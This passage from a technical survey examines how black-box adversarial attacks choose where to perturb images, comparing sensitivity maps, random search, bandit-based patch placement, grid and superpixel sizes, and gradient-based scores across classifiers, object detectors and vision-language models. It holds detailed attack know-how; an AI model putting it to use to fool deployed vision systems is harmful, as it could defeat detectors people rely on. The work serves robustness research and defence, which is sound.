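| 196 squares | 10 | best 20 | 420 | 197 |
| 196 squares | 10 | best 10 | 2,883 | 197 |

If a rough choice of individual values is enough, random search takes far less computation than a map. On a coarse grid, a map takes about as much computation as a rough search and much less than a precise one. CornerSearch's poor results are therefore weak evidence against maps of regions.

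Real classifiers aren't linear, so it helps that the search tests each change together with the changes already made. The formula leaves out this advantage. Like remeasuring the map after each change, this solves the bicycle problem from the previous section, but it doesn't solve the banana problem unless a single update happens to cover both bananas.

### Moving an adversarial patch

Patch-RS, another attack in the Sparse-RS family, applies random search to a single square adversarial patch. Most updates recolour a small square inside the patch, and the others move the whole patch by a random amount. At first, a move can shift the patch by up to three quarters of the image's width or height, and this maximum shrinks to zero by the end of the search. The attack keeps an update only if the loss falls.

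With a patch of 20 by 20 pixels, about 0.8% of the image, and 10,000 queries, Patch-RS succeeded on 87.8% of images on VGG-16 and 79.5% on ResNet-50. The longer preprint version, *Sparse-RS* (2020), also varies how the attack divides its queries between moving the patch and changing its pattern:

| Moves : pattern changes | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| 9:1 | 76.8% | 72.0% |
| 4:1 | 82.4% | 75.3% |
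| 1:1 | 86.8% | 79.6% |
| 1:4 | 87.8% | 79.5% |
| 1:9 | 87.5% | 78.4% |

The attack does clearly worse when it spends most of its queries on location, but spending anywhere from a tenth to half of them gives similar results. At the 1:4 ratio, an attack that uses its whole budget tests 2,000 moves, which takes about as many queries as making ten maps of 196 squares. But each move tests the attacker's current pattern, while a map uses grey squares or noise that only approximate it. The comparison doesn't include a patch that stays in its starting position, so it doesn't show the total benefit of moving the patch.

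A related attack in the preprint can change only a fixed frame, two pixels wide, around the edge of the image. It succeeded on 94.0% of images on ResNet-50 with the same query limit. The frame covers more than four times the area of the patch, so the result shows that a larger area can make up for a fixed location. It isn't evidence that edges are good places to attack.

### Several shapes at once

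*IMPACT* (Yang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that chooses the number, shape, location and content of several irregular patches, which can cover two distant regions when a single square can't. The attack first uses differential evolution, which keeps a population of candidates and creates new ones from the differences between them. It then refines the patches' content with a second search.

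Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026), in *STROKE*, use a simpler method with thin rectangles, or strokes, at random positions and angles and in random colours. In the main untargeted tests, each stroke is 24 pixels long and one or two pixels wide. The attack has two phases:

1. Try 25 random strokes and add the one that leaves the original class with the lowest probability. Repeat until the strokes cover the planned area. In a targeted attack, choose the stroke that gives the target class the highest probability.
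2. Remove one stroke, try 25 replacements, and use the best one only if it improves on the old stroke. Repeat for each stroke in turn.

The first phase adds the best of the 25 strokes even if all of them make things worse. Covering 1% of the image takes at least 21 strokes, and therefore at least 525 queries, unless the attack succeeds sooner.

Replacing strokes seems to matter most when the area is small. In a test on ResNet-50 with slightly different strokes, the second phase raised success from 64.0% to 84.6% at 1% of the area, and from 95.6% to 99.4% at 2%. The version without replacements stopped once it had placed its strokes, so it used far fewer queries, and some of the gain may come just from trying more strokes.

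Gupta and colleagues tested STROKE on 500 ImageNet images that each model classified correctly. These are some of the success rates, with the source of the rivals' results:

| Test | STROKE | IMPACT | Patch-RS | Rivals' results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, untargeted, 1% area, 5,000 queries | 95.2% | 85.6% | 80.2% | From the IMPACT paper |
| ResNet-50, targeted, 1% area, 5,000 queries | 20.2% | 24.6% | 7.6% | From the IMPACT paper |
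| ResNet-50, untargeted, 2% area, 10,000 queries | 98.4% | 95.8% | 92.4% | Matched rerun |
| ViT-B/16, untargeted, 1% area, 10,000 queries | 95.8% | – | 82.1% | Separate rerun |
| ViT-B/16, untargeted, 2% area, 10,000 queries | 95.2% | – | 94.3% | Separate rerun |

Only the third row comes from runs that used the same images and hardware and counted queries the same way. In those runs, STROKE averaged 796 queries, against 839 for IMPACT and 1,557 for Patch-RS. It took 0.22 seconds per image, about 100 times as fast as IMPACT. STROKE's lead of 15 percentage points over Patch-RS in the first row comes from comparing results across two papers, though the rerun in the fourth row supports a gap of similar size. At 2% of the area, the gap nearly disappears, but STROKE still used fewer than half as many queries.

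Even the matched rerun doesn't give the two attacks equal area on every image. STROKE stops adding strokes when the average coverage across a batch of images reaches the limit, and images it has already attacked successfully still count toward that average. If the attack succeeds on half the images at 0.3% coverage, the others can reach 1.7% before the average reaches 1%. STROKE may therefore have more area available on the images that are hardest to attack, while Patch-RS uses the same patch size on every image.

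STROKE's advantage over Patch-RS probably comes more from its scattered shapes than from a better way of finding locations, since both attacks propose positions at random. Circles and ellipses of about the same area also had high success rates on ResNet-50, between 95.2% and 96.8%.

### Learning which locations work

Random search keeps its best image but learns nothing general from the proposals it rejects. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026) describes PatchBandit, an attack that does learn from earlier tests. It targets object detectors, which draw a box around each object and assign the object a label and a confidence score. The attack tries to suppress the class with the highest confidence, and enlarges its adversarial patch when progress stalls.

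PatchBandit describes each possible location by four numbers: how close it is to an object's box, how much it overlaps the box, how varied its texture is, and whether it touches the image's border. It assumes that the reward, which is the fall in the detector's confidence, is a weighted sum of these numbers plus random error. Because the weights are unknown, it keeps a probability distribution over them with mean A⁻¹b and covariance σ²A⁻¹. The matrix A records the features of the locations it has tested, and the vector b records the rewards that followed.

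It chooses locations by Thompson sampling, which means drawing one set of weights at random from this distribution and acting as if they were correct. In a simplified example with invented numbers, there are two features, overlap with a dog and texture. A starts as the identity matrix, b is zero and σ is 0.3. Suppose the first draw gives weights of 0.3 for overlap and −0.1 for texture:

| Location | Features (φ) | Score from the draw | Expected reward after the test |
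|---|---|---|---|
| On the dog | (1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Edge of the dog | (0.5, 0) | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Grass | (0, 1) | −0.10 | 0.09 |

The attack puts the patch on the dog, where the best version it tests lowers the confidence by 0.4. It then adds φφᵀ to A and 0.4φ to b, which moves the average weights from zero to about 0.18 and 0.09. The dog now has the highest expected reward, but the weights are still uncertain enough that the grass will score above the dog in about a third of draws. The attack therefore keeps exploring, but less as evidence builds up.

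At the chosen location, PatchBandit adds several random noise patterns to the patch and measures the reward for each. It then adjusts the patch towards the patterns that earned higher rewards. It keeps updating the same patch as it changes location, which complicates the learning. A location tested late can earn a higher reward simply because the patch is better by then.

To test the location features, MohajerAnsari and colleagues ran a version without them on three detectors:

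| Detector | Success with features | Success without | Median queries with features | Median queries without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 77.5% | 78.9% | 1,079 | 1,013 |
| Faster R-CNN | 89.7% | 89.6% | 177 | 353 |
| YOLOS | 59.1% | 61.3% | 290 | 283 |

Removing the features made little difference to attack success on any detector but doubled the median number of queries on Faster R-CNN. The table labels the version without features "ε-greedy", which is the name of a different selection rule that usually picks the best location so far and sometimes picks one at random. If the selection rule also changed, the test doesn't isolate the effect of the features.

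The features also rely on ground-truth boxes, the correct object positions supplied with the dataset. A real attacker wouldn't have these, but could draw boxes by hand or use the ones the detector returns for the clean image.

The paper's query counts conflict. For the attack with medians of 1,079 on YOLOv5 and 177 on Faster R-CNN above, another table gives 49 and 8. The smaller numbers probably count iterations of 22 queries each, and the larger ones total queries, including one for the clean image, since 22 × 49 + 1 = 1,079 and 22 × 8 + 1 = 177. The paper uses 49 to argue that PatchBandit needs over a thousand times fewer queries than an earlier attack with a limit of 110,000. With 1,079, the ratio is about 100. For YOLOS, both tables give 290, which doesn't fit the formula, so it is unclear whether that number counts queries or iterations.

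### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares a map made in advance with an adaptive search while keeping the attack the same. Sparse-RS and CornerSearch combine pixels differently, STROKE and Patch-RS use different shapes, and both versions of PatchBandit adapt. HardPatch compared its ranking with a random order, not with a search. *InfraQR* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) keeps the location the same and varies the attack. It slides a grey square around the edge of an infrared image, chooses the position where a substitute model's score for the true class is lowest, and uses that position for four different attacks. This allows a fair comparison of patterns, but not of ways to choose a location.

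*Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* holds the patch's pattern fixed and varies its position. On ResNet-50, one adversarial patch of 50 by 50 pixels succeeded on 39% of images at a random position and on 46% at the position chosen by a segmentation model, but 84% of images had at least one position where it worked. The segmentation model therefore achieved only a small part of the possible improvement over random placement, and an attacker who kept trying positions could in principle achieve the rest. The benchmark found the successful positions by testing thousands per image, and it didn't include a search with a limited number of queries.

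Patch-RS would be a good basis for the missing test. One version would spend 197 queries on a map and then keep the patch at the best location. A second would search for the location as usual, and a third would use the map only to choose where the search starts. All three would use the same pattern updates and the same total number of queries. The control would be a patch fixed at a random position.

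Whether a map reduces the total number of queries may well depend on how hard the attack is. The median untargeted Patch-RS attack on ResNet-50 took 438 queries, so a map would have to save almost half of them to make up for the queries used to build it. Targeted attacks with a 40 by 40 patch took 30,290 queries on average, so saving less than 1% of them would be enough.

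## How large the regions should be

An attacker chooses the size of the regions used to measure sensitivity and the size of the area finally perturbed, and the two don't have to match. For example, an attacker can measure a 224 by 224 image in squares 14 pixels wide, then decide where to place an adversarial patch 56 pixels wide by adding the scores of the 16 squares under each possible position. If the scores are additive, this compares 169 positions, while measuring in 56-pixel squares compares only 16. Many experiments change both sizes at once, which makes it hard to tell which one mattered.

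### The cost of smaller squares

Halving the side of the squares quadruples their number. On a 224 by 224 image, squares 56, 28, 14 and 7 pixels wide give 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 regions. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) points out that covering every square takes the same number of queries wherever the evidence is, so most of the queries may fall on empty sky. For an image of a billion pixels, 32,768 on each side, a map of squares 16 pixels wide would take about 4.2 million queries.

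Covering a smaller square also changes the output less. Suppose that covering one 56-pixel square lowers a probability by 0.08, and that the evidence is spread evenly across the square. Suppose also that each reading of the output has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The table shows how many times the attacker must repeat each measurement to keep the standard error at or below a quarter of the effect. These counts exclude queries for the clean image.

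| Side of square | Regions | Effect of one square | Repeats | Total queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | 16 | 0.08 | 1 | 16 |
| 28 | 64 | 0.02 | 4 | 256 |
| 14 | 256 | 0.005 | 64 | 16,384 |
| 7 | 1,024 | 0.00125 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |

The repeats are necessary only if the classifier's output is random. With a deterministic classifier, the totals equal the number of regions, although rounding to two decimals would still hide most effects in the last row. Randomness in the attacker's probe noise is less of a problem because the spread of the drifts shrinks along with the effect, so the RMS of ten draws has about the same relative error at every region size.

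If the whole effect comes from a detail 7 pixels wide, such as an eye, the small square containing it still moves the output by 0.08. The finest grid then needs no repeats and narrows the location from 3,136 pixels to 49. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) describes the same tradeoff for maps that explain a classifier's mistakes, where coarse grids favour diffuse cues and fine grids may capture local ones better but become noisy if the regions are too small.

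Covering a large square can also reveal evidence that a finer map would miss, for example when the square contains both halves of the dog's face. But if one part of the square supports the class and another supports a rival class, the two effects may cancel out.

### Coarse-to-fine search

An attacker can avoid most of the queries a fine map needs by measuring large squares first and splitting only the promising ones. Suppose they start with 16 squares of 56 pixels and split the best four into quarters, then repeat this at 28 and 14 pixels. Each of the four sizes takes 16 tests, so with one query for the clean image, the attacker reaches 7-pixel squares after 65 queries. Testing every 7-pixel square would take 1,025.

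*Believe The HiPe* (2021) uses this approach to explain classifiers. It covers overlapping squares with their local average colour, drops those with little effect, and divides the rest until the squares are 4 pixels wide. This made it about ten times as fast as earlier methods that need only a model's outputs. The overlap helps when an important detail sits on the border between two squares. But if a large square scores low because its effects cancel out, or because the same evidence appears elsewhere in the image, the method never tests the smaller squares inside it.

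PAR, the label-only attack, removes noise square by square and splits the squares whose noise it could not remove. Shi and colleagues tested different starting and stopping sizes for the squares on VGG-19, a convolutional network, and on a small transformer with 16-pixel tokens. After PAR finished, the Boundary Attack used what was left of 1,000 queries. The query counts below are for PAR alone, but the noise levels are median L2 sizes after both attacks.

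| First size | Last size | Transformer: PAR queries | Transformer: final noise | VGG-19: PAR queries | VGG-19: final noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | 56 | 17 | 10.35 | 17 | 6.21 |
| 112 | 7 | 249 | 8.76 | 196 | 4.31 |
| 56 | 28 | 50 | 9.67 | 46 | 5.54 |
| 56 | 14 | 121 | 9.17 | 101 | 4.88 |
| 56 | 7 | 247 | 8.62 | 203 | 4.34 |
| 28 | 7 | 290 | 9.01 | 238 | 4.60 |
| 14 | 7 | 449 | 9.17 | 415 | 4.79 |

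Starting with large squares saves queries. On the transformer, starting at 56 pixels instead of 14 cut PAR's queries by 45% and the final noise by 6%. Starting at 112 made little further difference. The medians in this test are not directly comparable with those in the main tests, where PAR followed by the Boundary Attack reached a median noise of 11.1 on the same transformer with the same square sizes. The paper doesn't explain why they differ.

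The query counts also indicate how much of the image stays noisy, because each square that keeps its noise produces four smaller squares to test in the next round. If the counts include only removal tests, about 53% of the transformer's image area was still noisy after the 56-pixel round, 28% after the 28-pixel round and 12% after the 14-pixel round. When PAR started at 14 pixels, about 19% was still noisy after the first round, although that round alone took 256 queries.

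The best stopping size depends on what else the attacker could do with the queries. Lowering it from 28 to 7 pixels took about 197 more queries on the transformer and cut the final noise by 11%. In another test, Shi and colleagues let PAR continue from 56 pixels down to single pixels. It used 831 queries and reached a final noise of 8.97, slightly worse than stopping at 7 and switching to the Boundary Attack. If the noise is spread evenly, removing it from a 56-by-56-pixel square cuts its squared L2 size by a sixteenth, while removing it from one pixel cuts that size by about one part in 50,000.

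Starting with squares 7 pixels wide and shrinking them to 1 pixel gave the worst result, with median noise of 24.93 on the transformer and 13.05 on VGG-19. There are 1,024 squares at the starting size, so PAR ran out of queries before it could test each of them once. The high noise therefore reflects the query limit more than the accuracy of small squares.

### Alignment with a transformer's tokens

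An attacker's grid may not line up with a vision transformer's tokens. Suppose that covering one token lowers a probability by 0.08, and covering any of its neighbours has no effect. An aligned map shows a single square with a score of 0.08. If the grid is half a token off in both directions, four squares each cover a quarter of that token. If the effect is proportional to the area covered, each square scores 0.02, and the map shows a faint blur two squares wide.

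Repeatedly halving a 224 by 224 image soon produces squares that don't line up with the 16-pixel tokens. A 112-pixel square covers exactly seven tokens along each side, but a 56-pixel square covers three and a half. An attacker who knows the token size could use squares of 32, then 16, then 8 pixels, which line up with the token boundaries. Shi and colleagues deliberately made no assumption about token size. They found much the same pattern on VGG-19, which has no tokens, so misalignment probably isn't the main reason some sizes worked better than others.

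The direct evidence on alignment comes from adversarial patches optimized with white-box access, not from sensitivity maps. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, a finished 16-pixel patch fooled DeiT-tiny on only about 2.5% of images after a one-pixel shift, but on 28% to 29% after a shift of a whole token in one direction. Optimizing the patch at a random, usually misaligned position reduced success less, from 61.5% to 47.9% on DeiT-small. *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (2023) argues that needing exact alignment makes such patches impractical in real scenes, where misalignment is common.

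A stronger attack can make alignment with the token grid unimportant. Croce and Hein briefly optimized a 16-pixel patch at every aligned position and at every point where four tokens meet, then continued with the most promising 20% of each type. Both types fooled DeiT-S on every image, although the aligned patches achieved a much higher loss on average. On XCiT-S, a transformer that also uses convolutions, the aligned patches failed to fool the model on 6.7% of images and the unaligned patches failed on 4.9%. Alignment may therefore matter more when measuring the classifier's response than in the final attack, since a simple probe can't adapt its pattern to the token boundaries.

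Squares smaller than a token may also give weak signals on a transformer. In *Adversarial Token Attacks on Vision Transformers*, Joshi, Jagatap and Hegde (2021) attacked five squares per image, and more on larger inputs. Transformers were about as robust as ResNets or better when the squares were smaller than a token, but became more vulnerable than ResNets as the squares approached token size. Joshi et al. conclude that transformers can compensate for changes within a token. Smaller squares also altered fewer pixels, but this was true for both kinds of network, so it doesn't explain why their relative robustness changed.

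Even whole-token probes may be weak if the noise isn't optimized. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, applying severe but ordinary corruptions, such as noise and blur, to 32 of the 196 tokens changed DeiT-small's label on only 1.8% of images. A probability can change without changing the label, but an attacker measuring one token at a time should expect many of the changes to be small.

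### Grids or superpixels

A grid square on the edge of a dog contains both fur and grass, and its score mixes the two. Superpixels avoid much of this mixing because they follow edges, and computing them takes no queries. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* notes that the result depends on how well the segmentation algorithm works. Superpixels also needn't line up with a transformer's token boundaries, so they can blur its scores as an offset grid does.

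Superpixels vary in size, which complicates ranking. Suppose covering a superpixel of 1,000 pixels lowers a probability by 0.10, and covering one of 200 pixels lowers it by 0.05. The first ranks higher, but the second has 2.5 times the effect per pixel. An attacker who can change only a limited area should usually divide each drop in probability by the superpixel's area before ranking.

The clearest test of region shape in an attack comes from Oe and colleagues. Their Superpixel Attack shifts every pixel value up or down by a fixed amount, then reverses the direction in one superpixel and one colour channel at a time, keeping the changes that help. It uses SLIC, an algorithm that groups pixels by

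colour distance + α × spatial distance

A large α makes position dominate. At α = 1,000 the regions become equal squares, while the usual value of 10 lets them follow colours. Oe and colleagues varied α on a ResNet-18 while keeping the search method the same. Regions with little colour variation and a compact shape worked best. They measured compactness as

4π × area / perimeter²

Compactness equals 1 for a circle and 0.79 for a square. A strip of 4 by 49 pixels has the same area as a 14 by 14 square, but its compactness is only 0.22.

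They then compared the full attack with four rivals that use squares or other rectangles. Across 19 ImageNet models, most of them trained to resist attacks, its success rate after 1,000 queries was on average 2.1 percentage points higher than the best rival's. On an ordinary ResNet-50, its success rate was 87.3% after 1,000 queries, compared with 84.6% for the best rival, but after 100 queries it was lower, at 47.5% compared with 50.1%. The attack also uses a new search method, so superpixels may not account for the whole difference.

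Superpixel Attack also works from coarse to fine, aiming for 4 regions, then 16, 64 and 256. Testing three colour channels in each region takes about 1,020 queries, so a budget of 1,000 runs out near the end of the 256-region round, when an average superpixel covers roughly the area of a 14-by-14-pixel square. The attack tests regions in random order without mapping the classifier's sensitivity, so its results are more direct evidence for using superpixels to change an image than for using them to measure sensitivity.

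*Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* compared two ways of dividing an image for measurement, a 7 by 7 grid and SLIC with 49 starting centres, and found that the division mattered more than the scoring formula. The tests used convolutional networks and judged explanations rather than attacks, so an attacker would still need to test which division gives better locations for a particular perturbation.

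### How much area to perturb

The area an attack needs depends on how far it may change each pixel. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* tested attacks with white-box access and no limit on pixel changes. One token-sized patch, about 0.5% of the image, fooled DeiT-small on 61.5% of images, two patches on 95.4%, and four on 100%. ResNet-50 needed more area, with one patch fooling it on 30.6% of images and four on 87.2%.

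Attacks that make only faint changes need much larger regions. *Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) confined white-box attacks on Inception-V3 to a central part of each image. Projected gradient descent, which takes repeated gradient steps within an L-infinity limit, succeeded on every image when it could change 75% or 100% of the pixels. Its success rate fell to 84% at half the area and 36% at a quarter, where it also needed about 24 times as many steps as on the full image. The test used only 50 images, and a region chosen for its sensitivity might have done better than the centre.

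How the attacker divides the area matters too. Joshi and colleagues compared 256 separately chosen pixels with one 16 by 16 square of the same area. The separate pixels were more effective on seven of eight models. On ResNet-101, the attack failed on 23.6% of images with separate pixels and 49.5% with the square. Scattered pixels are harder to use in a physical attack, and finding them without gradients takes many more queries.

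HardPatch, the attack on vision-language models, uses the same grid for measuring and perturbing. Ai and colleagues varied the grid and the maximum number of perturbed regions. The table shows their targeted results on MS-COCO, averaged over four models and three tasks. Clean images have an average similarity of 0.453 to the target text.

| Grid | Regions perturbed, at most | Share of image | Average similarity |
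|---|---|---|---|
| 7 by 7 | 1 | 2.0% | 0.655 |
| 7 by 7 | 2 | 4.1% | 0.745 |
| 7 by 7 | 3 | 6.1% | 0.814 |
| 7 by 7 | 4 | 8.2% | 0.845 |
| 7 by 7, random order | 4 | 8.2% | 0.702 |
| 5 by 5 | 4 | 16.0% | 0.855 |
| 9 by 9 | 4 | 4.9% | 0.832 |

Each extra region adds less than the one before, partly because HardPatch stops once the similarity passes 0.8. Perturbing the two highest-ranked regions works better than perturbing four random ones, despite covering half the area, so a good ranking can make up for a smaller perturbation. But perturbing four random regions still works better than perturbing only the highest-ranked one.

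The coarser grids scored slightly higher, which Ai and colleagues attribute to the larger number of perturbed pixels. The test therefore doesn't show whether 25, 49 or 81 regions give the best measurements. *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) found the same problem with medical scans, where some regions did better in deletion tests partly because removing them affected more of the scan.

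Smaller regions do better, however, in two rows with similar total areas. Four regions on the 9 by 9 grid cover 4.9% of the image and reach 0.832, while three on the 7 by 7 grid cover 6.1% and reach 0.814. Smaller regions may let HardPatch avoid unhelpful pixels, but it optimizes each region separately, so four regions also get a third more updates than three. A fairer test would use the same total number of updates to compare two regions on the 5 by 5 grid, four on the 7 by 7 and seven on the 9 by 9, since each set covers 8% to 9% of the image.

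An attacker can also enlarge the area only when necessary, as PatchBandit does against object detectors. MohajerAnsari and colleagues compared its growing patch with patches fixed at 80 and 160 pixels wide. The query counts for the 80-pixel patch are estimates based on the number of iterations.

| Detector | Patch | Success | Median area | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | Growing | 77.5% | 8.3% | 1,079 |
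| YOLOv5 | Fixed, 160 pixels | 71.1% | 14.8% | 133 |
| YOLOv5 | Fixed, 80 pixels | 48.2% | 3.7% | 441 |
| Faster R-CNN | Growing | 89.7% | 0.9% | 177 |
| Faster R-CNN | Fixed, 160 pixels | 79.6% | 14.8% | 111 |
| Faster R-CNN | Fixed, 80 pixels | 66.2% | 3.7% | 111 |

On YOLOv5, the large fixed patch used about an eighth as many queries as the growing one, but it covered nearly twice the area and succeeded less often. On Faster R-CNN, the growing patch is clearly the better choice unless queries are very limited, because it cut the median area by a factor of 16 for 66 extra queries. Its higher success rate on YOLOv5 is harder to explain, since the growing patch can also reach 160 pixels. It may succeed more often because its pattern is already partly optimized when it reaches full size, or because it gets more attempts.

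Growing the patch uses many queries because the attack stays too long at sizes that don't work. A version that enlarged the patch sooner cut the median on YOLOv5 from 1,079 queries to 529, with the same median area and a success rate of 77.7%. On Faster R-CNN, it saved only 22 queries and more than doubled the median area, from 0.9% to 2.1%, because many images needed only the smallest patch.

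## Comparison with gradients, class activation maps and attention

An attacker with white-box access can score each region using the gradient, the network's internal feature maps or its attention weights, without disturbing regions one at a time. These scores take far less computation than a map built from queries. They also measure different things, as a short calculation shows.

### What each measurement captures

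Let f be the number the attacker wants to raise, such as the logit margin, and let δ be a change confined to region i. A second-order Taylor expansion approximates the effect of the change:

f(x + δ) − f(x) ≈ g_i · δ + ½ δᵀ H_ii δ

The vector g_i is the gradient inside the region, and the matrix H_ii holds the second derivatives, which describe how the gradient changes as the pixels change.

Suppose δ is random noise whose entries are independent, with mean zero and variance s². The first term then averages to zero. In the second term, products of different entries also average to zero, and only the squared entries remain. The mean drift is therefore about half of s² times the trace of H_ii, the sum of its diagonal entries. The RMS drift depends mainly on the first term, whose average square is s² times the squared L2 norm of g_i. The same expansion covers the other measurements and the best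 possible small attacks:

| Measurement or attack | Approximate change in f |
|---|---|
| Mean drift | ½ s² × trace of H_ii |
| RMS drift | s × L2 norm of g_i |
| Covering the region with zeros | −(sum of gradient × pixel value) |
| Removing noise from the region | −(sum of gradient × noise) |
| Best change with L2 size r | r × L2 norm of g_i |
| Best change with L-infinity size e | e × L1 norm of g_i |

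The mean drift doesn't contain the gradient, so the RMS is usually the better guide for an attacker who will optimize the pattern.

Covering a region measures the signed sum of its pixels' contributions, which can cancel. If a region is uniformly grey and the gradient is +1 on half of its pixels and −1 on the other half, covering it with black leaves the output unchanged to first order. If an attacker instead brightens the first half and darkens the second, both changes increase the output and their effects add.

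For noise removal, f is the margin by which the wrong label leads, and the gradient has to be the one at the noisy image, not the clean one. Call the current margin m and the noise in the region z_i. The label stays wrong until the removed noise has cost the attacker m, so the smallest share of its noise that the region must keep is about

Sens ≈ 1 − m / (g_i · z_i)

or 0 if g_i · z_i is no larger than m. Sens therefore depends on the particular noise in the region as well as on the gradient. Noise that happens to be at right angles to the gradient gives a Sens of 0 even where the model is very responsive.

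### When noise ranks the wrong region first

RMS drift and the best L2 attack both depend on the L2 norm of the gradient, so for small changes they rank regions in the same order. Under an L-infinity limit, the best attack moves every value by e in whichever direction helps, and its gain depends on the L1 norm instead. The two orders can disagree. Take two greyscale regions of 8 by 8 pixels, with s and e both equal to 0.01:

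| Region | Gradient | L2 norm | L1 norm | RMS drift | Best L-infinity gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 10 on one pixel, 0 elsewhere | 10 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| H | 1 on each of 64 pixels | 8 | 64 | 0.08 | 0.64 |

G ranks first by response to noise, but an attacker limited to changes of 0.01 per pixel gains more than six times as much in H as in G. Most of the effect of random noise in H cancels because the noise pushes some pixels the right way and others the wrong way, whereas an optimized pattern pushes them all the right way.

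For a region with n input values, the L1 norm of the gradient is between 1 and √n times its L2 norm. A square of 16 by 16 colour pixels has 768 values, so two squares with the same RMS drift can differ by a factor of up to 28 in what an L-infinity attack could gain. The real gap is usually much smaller. For example, if the gradient entries in every region are normally distributed around zero, the L1 norm is about 0.8√n times the L2 norm, and the rankings agree apart from chance variation.

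An attacker with only score access can reduce the problem by measuring smaller squares and adding up their RMS drifts. Splitting each region above into four quarters gives G a total of 10 and H a total of 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 16, in units of s, which puts the two regions in the right order. The split takes four times as many queries.

### Where the expansion fails

The approximation holds only for small changes. An attacker can check whether the noise is weak enough without needing the gradient, because halving the noise should halve the RMS drift and quarter the mean drift. If it doesn't, the noise is too strong for the formulas above. Covering a region or adding an adversarial patch is usually too large a change for the approximation, since either can shift pixel values by half of their range or more.

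Many networks also have kinks. A common source is the ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged. In networks with only ReLUs and linear layers, the logits' second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, so the trace formula predicts no mean drift. But noise can push a ReLU's input across the kink at zero. If the input starts exactly at zero, the mean output rises by about 0.4 times the standard deviation of the input, so the mean drift grows in proportion to s rather than s².

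The formulas also ignore clipping, so the L1 norm can include gains from brightening pixels that are already white. The expansion uses only H_ii, so it omits the second derivatives that link region i to other regions, which would show interactions between them.

Saturation causes larger errors. Attention weights, like class probabilities, come from a softmax function. Suppose one token out of 196 starts with an equal share of another token's attention, about 0.5%. If a strong pattern raises its raw attention score by 10, its share rises to about 99%, but a linear estimate from the gradient at the starting point gives less than 6%. A token that can draw most of the attention may therefore have a small gradient on the clean image.

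### Gradient saliency

Gradient saliency scores each pixel by the size of its gradient. Adding the absolute values over a region gives the L1 norm, and adding the squares gives the squared L2 norm. An attacker who has the model's weights can therefore choose the score that suits the limit on the attack, while noise queries mostly provide only the L2 score.

Query access can in principle recover the gradient itself. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Forward Learning for Gradient-based Black-box Saliency Map Generation*, add Gaussian noise to the image, multiply each output by the noise that produced it, and average:

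estimated gradient = (1 / (r s²)) × Σₖ f(x + zₖ) zₖ

A pixel gets a positive gradient estimate if the output tends to be higher when the noise at that pixel is positive. Subtracting f(x) from each output reduces the estimate's random error without changing its expected value. The estimate then uses the same changes in output that a sensitivity map records, so the same queries could produce both the estimate and the map.

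Estimating the gradient takes many more draws, however. Suppose a region of 768 values has a gradient of 1 everywhere. After ten draws, the estimate for each value has a standard deviation of about 8.8, which makes it nearly useless. The RMS drift depends only on the gradient's length, and its relative error after the same ten draws is about 22%. Reducing the standard deviation of the gradient estimate to 1 would take 769 draws per region, or about 150,700 for 196 regions, which is roughly the number needed to test every input value separately.

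Zhang and colleagues also restrict the noise to a random rectangular block in each query. They prove that this lowers the variance of the estimate, provided that each pixel receives noise as many times as it would with noise over the whole image. If a block covers a tenth of the image, meeting this condition takes ten times as many queries. In the linear approximation, with the clean output subtracted and the gradient spread evenly over the image, the two methods have the same variance for the same number of queries.

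### The rectangular occlusion attack

Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, compared covering with gradients as ways to place an adversarial patch. Their rectangular occlusion attack works in two stages:

1. Slide a grey rectangle over the image and record the classifier's loss, which is high when the probability of the true class is low. Keep the position with the highest loss.
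2. Run projected gradient descent inside the rectangle at that position.

On face photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, they moved the rectangle five pixels at a time, which gives a 70 by 70 pixel square 961 possible positions. To save computation, they also tried a version that computes the gradient once, adds up its squared values under each possible rectangle, and tests the grey rectangle only at the 30 positions with the highest sums. For traffic signs of 32 by 32 pixels, they moved the rectangle two pixels at a time and shortlisted ten positions.

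The sum of squares is the squared L2 norm, so it ranks positions in the same order as weak noise would. The full search needs only the probability of the true class, so an attacker with access to the classifier's scores can run its first stage. Computing the shortlist requires the classifier's weights.

Wu and colleagues wanted to build a defence, so they compared the searches by training classifiers on the images each one produced. If the full search finds positions that harm the classifier more, training on them should give a more robust model. On stop signs with adversarial stickers, the best model trained with the full search kept 90.5% accuracy after 1,000 attack steps, compared with 84% for its counterpart trained with the shortlist. But the full search did better in only five of the eight pairs of training settings.

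The results for the face models conflicted even more. With an adversarial patch over 20% of the image, training on squares gave 63.2% accuracy with the full search and 92.2% with the shortlist. Training on rectangles of 100 by 50 pixels reversed the order, with 81.2% for the full search and 57.5% for the shortlist. Such large differences in opposite directions suggest that something other than the quality of the positions affected accuracy, perhaps the variety of positions each model saw in training. An attacker would want to know which search gives the stronger attack on a fixed model, which the experiment doesn't measure.

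### Grad-CAM

A class activation map scores locations by the features a network finds there. Grad-CAM, the most widely used version, takes the feature maps from the last convolutional layer. Each feature map is a coarse grid that records how strongly one learned feature appears at each location. If Aᵏ is the k-th feature map, Grad-CAM calculates

map(i, j) = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ(i, j) )

where αₖ is the gradient of the class's score with respect to that feature map, averaged over all locations. Suppose there are two features with weights of 0.5 and −0.2. A location where they have strengths of 2 and 0 scores 1. A location where they have strengths of 0 and 3 comes to −0.6, which the ReLU turns into 0.

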